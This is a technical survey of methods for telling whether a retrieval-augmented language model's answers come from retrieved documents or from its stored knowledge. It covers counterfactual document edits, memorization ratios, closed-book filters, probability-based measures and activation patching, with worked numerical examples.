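# Separating retrieved context from parametric knowledge in retrieval-augmented generation with causal interventions

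## Retrieval-augmented generation, stored knowledge and causal interventions

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model documents fetched for a question before the model answers it. A retriever scores the documents in a collection against the question and selects a few. The language model, here called the generator, reads the question and the selected documents and writes the answer. Developers like RAG because a document collection is much easier to update than a trained model, and because readers can check an answer against its source.

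The generator in a retrieval-augmented system learned many facts in training, so it can answer many questions without a document. When it answers correctly with the right document in its context, the answer could have come from either the document or its training. Researchers try to separate the two with causal interventions. They change one thing, such as a name in the document or a vector inside the model, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the answer changes.

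### One question through the pipeline

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network turned every passage into a vector in advance, a second turned the question into a vector, and the inner product of the two vectors was the passage's score. The generator received each of the top passages (five or ten during training) separately, joined to the question, and the system combined the resulting predictions, giving more weight to those from passages with higher scores. Many systems now simply paste all the selected passages into one prompt.

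Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a system of the simpler kind. One of their questions was "Who plays Joker in Batman: The Dark Knight?" Their retriever, BM25, a formula that scores passages by the words they share with the question, returned five passages of roughly 100 tokens each (a token is a word or piece of a word). One passage, from the Wikipedia article on Heath Ledger, stated that he played the part. Another was a plot summary of a Batman television episode that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was instructed to use only the numbered passages and to end each sentence with one citation. It answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited the Ledger passage.

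That output looks fine, but the fact was almost certainly in the training data of a model trained on much of the public web.

### What the generator can answer without documents

Parametric knowledge, or memory, is what the generator can answer from its trained weights alone. Its closed-book answer is the one it gives when it sees only the question. The first RAG system already used memory. Lewis and colleagues measured 11.8% accuracy on questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of search-engine questions, for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. The system also combined memory and retrieved text within a single answer. When it wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, it relied strongly on a particular document for the first word and less for the rest, and the generator could finish the title without any document.

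How much a model can recall depends heavily on how famous the subject is. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested this with 14,000 questions about entities of varying popularity, and GPT-3 correctly answered only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encode 95–98% of them. A fact counts as encoded if the model, given the original article text up to the point where the answer appears, supplies the answer more often than not. The standard for being able to use a fact is stricter, requiring correct answers to four differently worded questions, two of which reverse the fact. Without intermediate reasoning, the same models failed that standard on 25–33% of the facts. Fame still affects recall in the leading models.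 They encode obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but the gap in recall between the two often exceeds 25%.

The gap between the two tests is a problem for RAG research because a wrong closed-book answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. A right answer with documents may therefore still come from the model's stored knowledge. The encoding test works by giving the model surrounding text that leaves the answer out, and a retrieved passage could plausibly help the model recall a fact in the same way, without stating it.

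### Why a matching answer does not show use

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. If a system says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so, the citation is correct. They call it faithful only if the document also had a causal impact on the statement. A model could produce the same text by generating "Berlin" from memory and then attaching a suitable document, a process they call post-rationalization.

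Khan and Bhuyan tested for it with the Joker question. They copied four words of the model's own answer into the passage about the television episode and ran the system again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the doctored passage, even though the Ledger passage was still there. This happened for 9–15% of the cited claims they tested across three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set built from web pages. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57% with a different and much larger model, but without a control run. One variant of Khan and Bhuyan's test shows why a control run matters. In that variant, 79–90% of answers cited the doctored passage, but all of those answers had also cited it before the doctoring.

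The planted words show that a citation can follow surface wording, but "Heath Ledger" could still have come from the first passage or the model's memory. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) argue that inputs and outputs alone can't establish whether a citation is faithful, so they examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on the same entity name appearing in both the document and the question. Its internal state at the answer was not among the most decisive factors. Citing may therefore run partly in parallel with answering, and a citation is weak evidence about the answer's source.

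Deleting the document is a better test than reading the citation. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) scores a document $d$ by how much less likely the same answer $y$ becomes once $d$ is gone from the set of documents $C$:

$$a(d) = \frac{1}{|y|}\left[\log p(y \mid q, C) - \log p(y \mid q, C \setminus \{d\})\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question, and dividing by the answer's length $|y|$ gives the drop per token. A large drop means that the answer depended on the document. A drop near zero is ambiguous. If the generator would have answered "Heath Ledger" from memory alone, deleting the Ledger passage changes little, whether or not the generator was using it. The answer is then overdetermined, because the document and memory are each sufficient to produce it. Overdetermination is the main reason researchers edit documents to contradict memory and examine the model's internals.

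### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current generators are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens and keeps a running vector for each token's position in the text. That vector is the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and every layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ as

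$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m$ the output of its feed-forward part, the MLP. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Because everything is a sum, researchers can ask what a single term contributed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) names this additive structure as the reason why one can study a single head or MLP without having to interpret the entire network at once.

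Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. For the current position, each head computes a weight for every earlier position, then brings in a weighted mix of the information there. The MLP processes each position separately, using only the vector at that position. The model turns the final vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token, so any information that determines the answer has to reach that position.

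In RAG, the Ledger passage sits at earlier positions, so its contents can reach the end of the prompt only through attention. But recall without a document requires both attention and MLPs, so we can't attribute the document to attention and memory to MLPs.

### Observing and intervening

One way to study these parts is to observe them. Researchers can record attention weights and see that a head puts most of its weight on the word "Ledger" in the document. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some piece of information from the internal vectors. Both methods help researchers decide which parts to investigate, but neither shows that the answer depends on what they found. A head can attend to a word and pass on something that later layers never use, and a probe can detect information that doesn't affect the output.

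In an experiment on models that infer a task from examples in the prompt, *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that probes identified the task with 100% accuracy at positions where transplanting the internal state transferred the task 0% of the time. Intervening on nearly all the relevant positions together did transfer the task, so a null result from one small intervention doesn't prove that the information is unused. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a difference in timing when they asked Qwen-2.5-3B which continent various countries are in. They could read off the country named in the question at early layers, well before the layers where altering that signal began to change the fact the model retrieved. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual compromise of using probes to shortlist components and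 interventions to test them.

### How a model recalls a fact with no document

The standard account comes from two studies of older GPT models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They scrambled the tokens naming the subject, then restored internal states one by one to see which brought the answer back. Over 1,000 statements, scrambling lowered the probability of the right word by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the last subject token in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. At this site, MLPs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at a second site, in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs receive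 a representation of the subject and output stored facts about it, which attention later copies to the last token.

Geva and colleagues traced the steps of factual recall in GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. First, early MLPs enrich the vector at the last subject token with many associations. Translating that vector for "Iron Man" into words gave "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor", among others. Cancelling the early MLP outputs cut the share of such related words by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%. Next, the last position picks up the relation, meaning the kind of attribute to predict. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute from the enriched vector. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject tokens lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

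In the last step, attention heads do more than copy. Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked the subject to the answer in 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and in 39% of those cases in GPT-J. Some of the model's stored knowledge is therefore in its attention heads, so finding that a head matters for an answer doesn't mean that the answer came from a document.

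Later work supports the broad findings. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the tracing results on Gemma-2-2B, and *Too Late to Recall* (2025) finds the same two sites in every language model it tests. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds them in four more models, including one that generates text by filling in masked tokens instead of from left to right.

It is less clear how much the early site depends on attention and how much on MLPs. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and concluded that Qwen models rely more on early attention than on MLPs. Restoring early attention outputs in Qwen-2.5-1.5B had a large effect, and so did zeroing them out over several layers. But cutting the single key attention layer out of the path removed only 8% of the effect, while cutting out the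 key MLP layer removed 84%. They think that information flowed around the severed attention layer. They may be right, but the figures fit better with a model that uses both attention and MLPs.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers simplistic and misleading. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, they looked for the smallest set of layers that must process an entity before the model can answer. This processing finishes early, on average by about layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. But it takes several layers, which are often not adjacent, and for more than 80% of the facts a second, deeper set of layers could replace the first. Nobody yet knows whether models use these alternative sets in normal operation.

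Even the MLPs' contribution is in some doubt. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a small transformer can store facts in the subject tokens' initial vectors and use the MLP only to select the requested fact. The proof doesn't establish that large models do this, and in GPT-2 Geva and colleagues found far fewer associations in the initial vectors than in the enriched ones.

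### The interventions

The simplest intervention for the Joker question is to edit the document. Replacing "Heath Ledger" with another actor's name produces a counterfactual document, one that contradicts what the model has stored. If the answer changes to the new name, the generator took that name from the document.

Activation patching copies internal states from a model's run on one document into its run on another to find which states account for the difference between the two answers. Attention knockout stops chosen positions from attending to others. For instance, blocking attention from the last position to the Ledger passage tests whether the answer depends on that direct connection.

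Researchers can also switch off individual heads or MLPs, or turn their output up or down, and see whether the answer shifts towards the document or towards the model's stored knowledge. Hochman and colleagues' backup routes complicate this test, because switching off a component that normally supplies the answer may change nothing if another set of layers takes over.

All but the first of these require access to the model's internals. Someone who can use a system only through its public interface can only edit the documents, if the system allows it.

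## Choosing questions and a measure that separate document from memory

Editing a document tells a researcher something only if the model had a different answer of its own to fall back on. The usual preparation has four steps:

1. Ask the model each question without a document, and keep the questions it answers correctly.
2. Replace the answer in the document with another of the same type, such as one city with another.
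3. Run the model on the original document and on the edited one.
4. In each run, score both the stored answer and the replacement.

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, used this procedure on ATLAS, a RAG system with a jointly trained retriever and generator. They asked it "What is the capital of Sweden?" and supplied the sentence "In 1634, Stockholm became the official capital of Sweden". ATLAS answered Stockholm with a probability of 0.84. When they replaced Stockholm with Milan in the sentence, ATLAS answered Milan with a probability of 0.95. When they also replaced Sweden with Italy, it answered Stockholm again, with a probability of 0.64. That last sentence doesn't contain the word "Stockholm", so the answer must have come from memory.

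In another of their examples, "Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634" produced Milan at 0.98, although the sentence has nothing to do with capitals. In a third, "Milan has been the capital since 1634" produced Stockholm at 0.51. A switch to the replacement therefore shows that the model took the name from the document, but not that it read the document correctly.

### The closed-book filter

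A model with no stored answer has to take whatever the document offers, so without the first step, ignorance looks like trust in the document. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced a widely used statistic that is open to this mistake, the memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model keeps its original answer after the edit, and $p_s$ is the share on which it switches to the substitute. Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that the model answered correctly when given the original passage, which doesn't show that it could have answered them without a passage. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio may just mean the model never knew the original answer.

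Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found clear cases of this. They tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters on six relations: capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, company founders and company headquarters. Several small models almost never gave the correct author of a book when the prompt named a different one, so they seemed to follow the context faithfully. But without a conflicting statement, all the GPT-2 models and every Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author 0% of the time, so they had no usable answer that could conflict with the prompt. For capitals and official languages, models above about 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of the answers, so a false statement in the prompt usually did conflict with an answer they could recall.

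The same problem affects comparisons between models. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models answer from memory more often, with a correlation of 0.53 across all relations. The correlation was 0.81 for book authors and company founders, where small models had little to recall, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages. Larger models probably appear to prefer memory partly because they know more.

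The choice is less clear for wrong closed-book answers. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, kept them because a wrong answer is stored in the model too. To check whether each model held its answer firmly, they had it write out the background to the answer, gave that text back to it as a document, and asked the question again. On PopQA, the question set from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, 2% to 17% of answers changed, depending on the model, and they dropped those questions. The check is also sensible for right answers, because one correct reply can be luck.

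Some questions can also be answered by a lucky guess. *When Not to Trust Language Models* warns that a model can guess nationality from clues in a person's name, and that models asked for a colour often say red. Correct guesses like these pass the closed-book filter even though the model may have stored nothing about the subject. Choosing relations with many possible answers helps. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses only questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

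Gekhman and colleagues also showed that the filter discards facts the model does have. They sampled 1,000 closed-book answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then trained a probe to judge whether a proposed answer was right. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Ranking an answer is easier than producing it, so it is debatable whether this counts as knowing. Either way, researchers can't treat the discarded questions as a control group in which the model has no memory of the answers.

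The questions that survive the filter are also an unusual sample. Farahani and Johansson required ATLAS to answer correctly both with and without the document. In one of their two sources, this left 101 questions about capitals but only four about composers and three about people's fathers. Results from filtered questions apply to facts that the model recalls easily, and users may rely on retrieval mostly for other facts.

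### Knowing what was in the training data

For most models, nobody outside the developer can check whether a fact was in the training data. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, used nanochat, a family of small models whose pre-training text is public. For each question in two standard sets, Natural Questions and SQuAD, they searched the text's 97 million documents and looked for the answer as an exact string in the top 100 results. A second language model then judged whether the surrounding passage answered the question. This removed coincidental matches, such as a mention of Rihanna in a passage about Icelandic musicians when the question was about a Justin Bieber song. They labelled 66% of the Natural Questions set and 71% of the SQuAD set as supported by the training data.

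A 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat model answered about 1% of the unsupported questions correctly without a document. On the supported questions from Natural Questions, even the best model, with 2.2 billion parameters, answered only 25% correctly. Models therefore often fail to recall answers that appeared in their training data.

The search and the closed-book test filter questions much better together than either does alone. If the training data support an answer and the model gives it in the closed-book test, the model more likely recalled it than guessed. The questions without support in the training data serve as a control group, which the closed-book test can't provide by itself. If an edited document influences the model as strongly on recalled questions as on these unsupported ones, memory does little to reduce the document's effect.

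With the original SQuAD passage in the prompt, the best model matched the expected answer on 72% of supported questions and 61% of unsupported ones. Gu and colleagues conclude that stored knowledge complements the passage. They may be right, but the two groups differ in more than the model's memory. For example, passages on familiar topics could be easier to read. Some labels are also wrong, because exact-string search misses answers that are worded differently. The method works only for models with open training data, which excludes the leading commercial models.

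### Replacing the answer

Longpre and colleagues established the standard edit, entity substitution. They replaced every mention of the answer in a passage with another entity of the same type (person, date, number, organization or location) from the same dataset. In one example, the edited passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan, rather than Germany, in 1917, and the model still answered Germany.

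The replacement's type matters because a model may reject an absurd answer for reasons unrelated to how well it remembers the fact. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with a name, on questions like those in the model's training set, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. In such cases, a high memory score partly measures how implausible the document is.

Replacements matched only by five broad types can still be nonsensical, so Farahani and Johansson drew each replacement from another answer to the same kind of question, such as a capital for a capital. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, sampled replacements in this way and still got an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, an American senator. Researchers also need to check that the replacement isn't itself correct. Fouilhé and colleagues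 dropped such pairs, which arise when a country has more than one capital.

After an answer in a passage is edited, the surrounding text can still point to the original. Xie and colleagues changed "Washington D.C." to "London" in a sentence that went on to mention the USA and the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. It may have remembered the capital, but it may equally have used the clues left in the text, in which case an answer scored as memory came partly from the document.

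### Running both versions

The run on the original document provides the baseline. Farahani and Johansson define the total effect of the edit as

$$TE = Y(\text{edited}) - Y(\text{original})$$

where $Y$ is whatever measure of the answer the researcher has chosen. Without the baseline, there's no way to tell whether a model that ignores "Milan" is relying on memory or can't extract answers from that kind of document at all.

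The comparison assumes that the edit changes only the answer's meaning, but editing can disturb a model in other ways. Longpre and colleagues tested this by replacing answers with other names for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". These edits create no conflict, yet the model gave neither name at least 15% of the time. A third run with such an edit is useful because it shows how much of the effect comes from altering the text itself.

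The original and edited documents also have to match in length and layout. Fouilhé and colleagues put a false statement about a capital in the prompt, then inserted 128 tokens of prose about plant cells between the statement and the question. In Pythia 2.8B, this raised the share of answers matching the false statement from 29% to 93%. When the filler came before the false statement instead, the share was only 41%. Results in other model families were mixed. Filler between the statement and the question raised the share by 16 percentage points in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, but lowered it by 28 points in the post-trained model of the same size and by 39 in a Ministral model. If an edited document is longer than the original, or has its answer in a different place, some of the measured effect may come from those differences rather than from the answer.

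Question wording had the largest effect in their study. The abstract reports an effect of up to 80 points, which appears to come from a test of the Pythia models alone. In the comparison of five wordings across all 31 models, the largest swing was 95 points, in Qwen3-14B. That model never favoured the memorized capital when the prompt ended in a plain question, but favoured it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". A single wording therefore can't establish how much a model relies on memory in general. The closed-book question should also use the same wording as the test with documents. This study instead used unfinished sentences for the recall check and questions for the main test.

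### Scoring the answers

The simplest measure is the text the model generates. Users see this text, and it is available even when a system doesn't reveal probabilities. But it shows no effect until the answer changes, and it needs rules for deciding which answer a reply contains. Longpre and colleagues found that replies such as "the astros" were counted as neither answer when the original was "the Houston Astros". Genuine third answers are also common, and the memorization ratio excludes them. Among the five models that Jeripity Venkata tested, DeepSeek V3 gave neither answer in 25.5% of replies in one condition.

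Probabilities are more sensitive. Farahani and Johansson used the log-ratio of the two answers:

$$Y = \log\frac{P(\text{counterfactual} \mid \text{context})}{P(\text{true answer} \mid \text{context})}$$

The measure is negative when the model favours the true answer and positive when it favours the replacement. This table illustrates the measure with invented numbers for two imaginary models that behave identically on the original document.

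| Document | P(Stockholm) | P(Milan) | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, both models | 0.80 | 0.002 | −5.99 |
| Edited, model A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.95 |
| Edited, model B | 0.70 | 0.20 | −1.25 |

For model A, the total effect is 1.95 − (−5.99) = 7.94. The odds of Milan against Stockholm rose from 1 to 400 to 7 to 1, a 2,800-fold increase, and the natural logarithm of 2,800 is 7.94. For model B, the effect is 4.74. Model B's most likely answer is still Stockholm, so a measure based on generated text would show no effect, even though the document made Milan a hundred times more probable.

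Measuring only Stockholm's probability would also mislead. It falls by only 0.10 in model B, and the drop doesn't show where the lost probability went.

The log-ratio also has weaknesses. If Stockholm stays at 0.80 and Milan rises from 0.002 to 0.02, the log-ratio rises by 2.3, a large increase for a change that no user would notice. It also rises by 2.3 if Milan stays at 0.002 while Stockholm drops from 0.80 to 0.08 and the probability of a third city rises by the difference. In that case the document has weakened the stored answer without supplying the new one. Researchers should report the two probabilities along with the ratio.

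Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object to a close relative, the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for two answers, which equals the log-ratio when each answer is a single token. They argue that such differences are hard to compare across models and datasets. Their alternative compares an answer's probability with evidence, $p_1$, to its probability without any, $p_0$, and divides the change by the largest change possible in that direction:

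$$\Delta P = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0} & \text{if } p_1 \ge p_0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{p_1 - p_0}{p_0} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They apply this to each possible verdict on a claim (true, false or none), flip the sign where the evidence should lower the probability, and average the results to get a score from −1 to 1. A rise in probability from 0.002 to 0.02 counts as only 0.018, so this score is better for judging whether a document mattered in practice, while the log-ratio is better for detecting small internal contributions.

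The probability of a name with several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer names tend to score lower. Subtracting the original run's score removes much of this bias because both runs score the same two strings.

Fouilhé and colleagues compared generated text with a forced choice, which records whether the model gives higher probability to the answer from memory or the answer from the context. Across models, the two methods agreed closely on how often the answer came from memory (a correlation of about 0.98) but less well on how often it came from the context (about 0.73), mainly because the models sometimes generated a third answer that the forced choice can't record. A forced choice can also overstate how well a model uses the context if the model is only repeating names. When the prompt stated that a city was *not* the capital, Pythia-160M still gave that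 city the higher probability 97% of the time, compared with 9% for Pythia-12B.

### Prompts that favour one source

Published estimates of how often models ignore documents vary widely. Longpre and colleagues' models kept their original answers in up to 20% of cases when trained on Natural Questions and up to 75% when trained on news questions. Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write coherent passages supporting false answers, and found that models readily accepted these passages. Given two such passages on PopQA questions, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7%.

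Jeripity Venkata's framework, published in May 2026, attributes such disagreements to three situations. If the model is only given one document, the quality of the document should matter most. If the model's own answer is also under consideration, for instance because the model has already stated it, the outcome should depend on how strong its parametric knowledge of the fact is. If the instructions specify which source to use, they should override both factors.

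The test used 450 PopQA questions and five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With one contradicting sentence before the question, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.4% of the time. That rate fell to 84.0% when GPT-5.5 had first answered the question in an earlier turn of the conversation, ranging from 94.6% for obscure subjects to 71.0% for famous ones. Claude, Llama and DeepSeek showed similar declines from obscure to famous subjects, but Gemini's rate barely changed. Instructions had the largest effect. In a smaller test of 100 questions, all five models followed the document essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it between 6% (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek) of the time.

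The experiment is good evidence that conversation structure and instructions matter, since Jeripity Venkata changed them while keeping the questions fixed, but it is weaker evidence for the other conclusions. Jeripity Venkata did not apply a closed-book filter to the questions, and the models answered only 40–62% of them correctly without a document. This affected at least Llama's results. In a variant where the prompt restated Llama's earlier answer, the model accepted the false claim on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right.

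Jeripity Venkata didn't vary document quality. The best evidence on its effect is still Xie and colleagues' comparison, in which the same models resisted word swaps but accepted generated passages. The generated passages were more coherent, but some also stated the false answer more than once, and Fouilhé and colleagues found that repetition alone made every Pythia model accept a false statement 85–97% of the time.

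It is also unclear whether the framework explains why *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found so little reliance on memory, with ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on TriviaQA. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the large number of passages. But the model that produced these low ratios had also received multiple passages per question during training, and could have learned to rely on them then.

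The framework implies that experiments should avoid prompts under which one source nearly always wins. If the model follows the document 98% of the time, there is almost no variation in which source its generated answers follow, and only probabilities can show whether memory still influences the model.

### Template documents and real ones

Farahani and Johansson ran their main experiments on one-sentence templates such as "The capital of [subject] is [object]." Templates contain no stray clues, and they put the subject and the answer in predictable places, which lets researchers average internal measurements over many questions. Farahani and Johansson got similar results on passages that ATLAS had retrieved itself, although they kept only passages with a single subject and a single answer.

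Hagström and colleagues compared two synthetic datasets with documents from real searches. To build the real collection, they gathered 1,329 claims from fact-checking organizations, retrieved evidence from the web, and had people label 5,490 claim-evidence pairs. Half of the automatically retrieved passages took no clear position or didn't contain enough to settle the claim, which never happens with templates. In the real collection, 58% of the supporting evidence contradicted the answer Llama 3.1 8B gave without evidence, compared with 97% in CounterFact, a template dataset common in research on model internals. Supporting evidence also had less effect on the models in the real collection than in the synthetic ones.

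Even 58% is probably high for ordinary use, since fact-checkers choose claims that people get wrong. The figures also may not apply to question answering, because judging a claim true or false is a different task from naming an answer.

Editing a real passage, as Longpre and colleagues did, keeps the length and messiness of retrieved text. But human raters found only 84% of the edited passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, and clues to the original answer may remain. Templates are better for finding which parts of a model carry an answer. We can't use them to measure how often a deployed system answers from memory, because they create the conflict artificially and leave out the common case in which document and memory agree.

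## Patching internal states

Editing a document shows whether the answer depends on its content. Researchers use activation patching, or causal tracing, to look for the internal states that carry this dependence. They copy a state from one run into another and let the model compute everything downstream as usual. If the answer moves towards the first run's answer, the copied state carried some of the information that made the two answers differ.

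### The three runs

Meng and colleagues established the standard procedure, using prompts such as the one about the Space Needle. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt while the researcher saves its internal states. In the corrupted run, the model reads the same prompt with random noise added to the vectors of the subject tokens, which usually stops it from giving the right answer. The third run repeats the corrupted run, including the noise, but restores one state to its clean value. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) applies this procedure to SpiritLM, a model that handles both speech and text.

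Documents allow a version without noise, because an edited document already makes the model answer differently. Farahani and Johansson ran ATLAS on the original document and on the edited one, then ran it on the original again with one state copied from the edited run. The difference between the first two runs is the total effect, as before. The indirect effect is the change that the copied state $M$ produces by itself:

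$$IE = Y(\text{original, with } M \text{ from edited}) - Y(\text{original})$$

Suppose a researcher takes the imaginary model A from the Stockholm example, saves its state at the word "Milan" after layer 10, and inserts that state at the position of "Stockholm" in the original document.

| Document | State at the answer token, layer 10 | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Stockholm) | its own | −5.99 |
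| Edited (Milan) | its own | 1.95 |
| Original (Stockholm) | copied from the edited run | −2.02 |

The total effect is 7.94 and the indirect effect is −2.02 − (−5.99) = 3.97, so this one state accounts for half of the total effect. Patching it raises the odds of Milan against Stockholm from 1:400 to about 1:7.5, so the model would still answer Stockholm.

Indirect effects at different places in the model don't sum to the total effect. The residual stream at layer 11 includes everything that was in it at layer 10, so each state might carry half of the total effect, but largely the same half.

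The direction of the patch matters too. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the clean state was necessary. The two tests can disagree badly when document and memory both supply Stockholm. A necessity test can miss a source the model was using, because corrupting a state on the document's route may change nothing if memory still supplies the answer. Restoring a state on memory's route in an otherwise corrupted run may bring Stockholm back, which makes memory look like the source even if the model copied the answer from the document in the clean run.

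### Noise, windows and scales

Tracing results depend on how the researcher corrupts the input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with swaps, such as replacing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". They restored groups of neighbouring MLP layers at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was barely visible with swaps. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps, depending on how many layers they restored together.

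Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise damages more of the model's processing than the fact under study, and they found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain attention heads put 58% of their attention on the right name, Mary, and copy it. Swapping the names kept this pattern with the roles reversed, but noise made the heads split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. When Zhang and Nanda restored an earlier group of heads that these heads depend on, performance recovered completely after a swap but only about halfway after noise. For some arithmetic tasks in the larger GPT-J, however, swaps gave a sharper peak than noise did.

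For documents, a swap is usually better than noise, since replacing "Stockholm" with "Milan" leaves a normal sentence. The replacement needs the same number of tokens as the original, or the positions in the two runs won't line up. Noise is useful when no such replacement exists, but its effect varies between random draws. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which traces how an analyst's presentation in the prompt affects models' numerical estimates, averages over ten draws.

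A single MLP or attention layer adds little to the residual stream, so restoring one often has almost no effect. Many researchers therefore restore a window of adjacent layers. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window with the sum of the effects of restoring its layers one at a time. The window typically gave a peak at least 20% higher, and 40% to 75% higher in the setting that Meng and colleagues had used. Restoring a window may stop corrupted information from re-entering between the layers, or the layers may together have an effect that none has alone. In either case, a peak at layer 15 with a ten-layer window measures the effect of restoring all ten layers. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

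They also advise against using the probability of the right answer as the outcome. If corruption has already pushed it close to zero, a component that works against the right answer can't push it much lower, so the tracing misses that component. The choice of outcome also affects which tokens appear to matter. With swaps, the effects at the last subject token added up to 4.3 times those at the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.2 times when they measured the logit difference. Researchers usually look for recall from memory at the last subject token, so measuring probability may make recall seem more concentrated there than it is.

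Finally, the researcher can report the raw effect or divide it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* does the latter, because that gap varies widely across models:

$$100 \times \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the probability of the answer is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.30 after restoration, the raw effect is 0.20 and the normalised effect is 40%. If the clean probability is 0.95 instead, the raw effect is the same but the normalised effect is 24%. Normalised effects can be misleading when the corruption barely changes the probability. With a clean probability of 0.60, a corrupted one of 0.59 and a restored one of 0.61, the normalised effect is 200%, and a few questions like this can dominate an average. *Trust, but Don't Verify* handles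 this by capping its values at the 5th and 95th percentiles. Dropping questions with a tiny gap between the clean and corrupted probabilities also works, if the researcher sets the threshold in advance.

### The first tracing study of RAG

Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply these methods to the use of retrieved context, in *From RAGs to rich parameters*. They took 1,209 incomplete statements from Meng and colleagues, such as "Eavan Boland was born in", which should be completed with "Dublin". For each statement, GPT-4 wrote five segments of about 20 words to serve as the retrieved text, and only one segment contained the answer. They had also tried real Wikipedia passages, but these made the measurements too variable.

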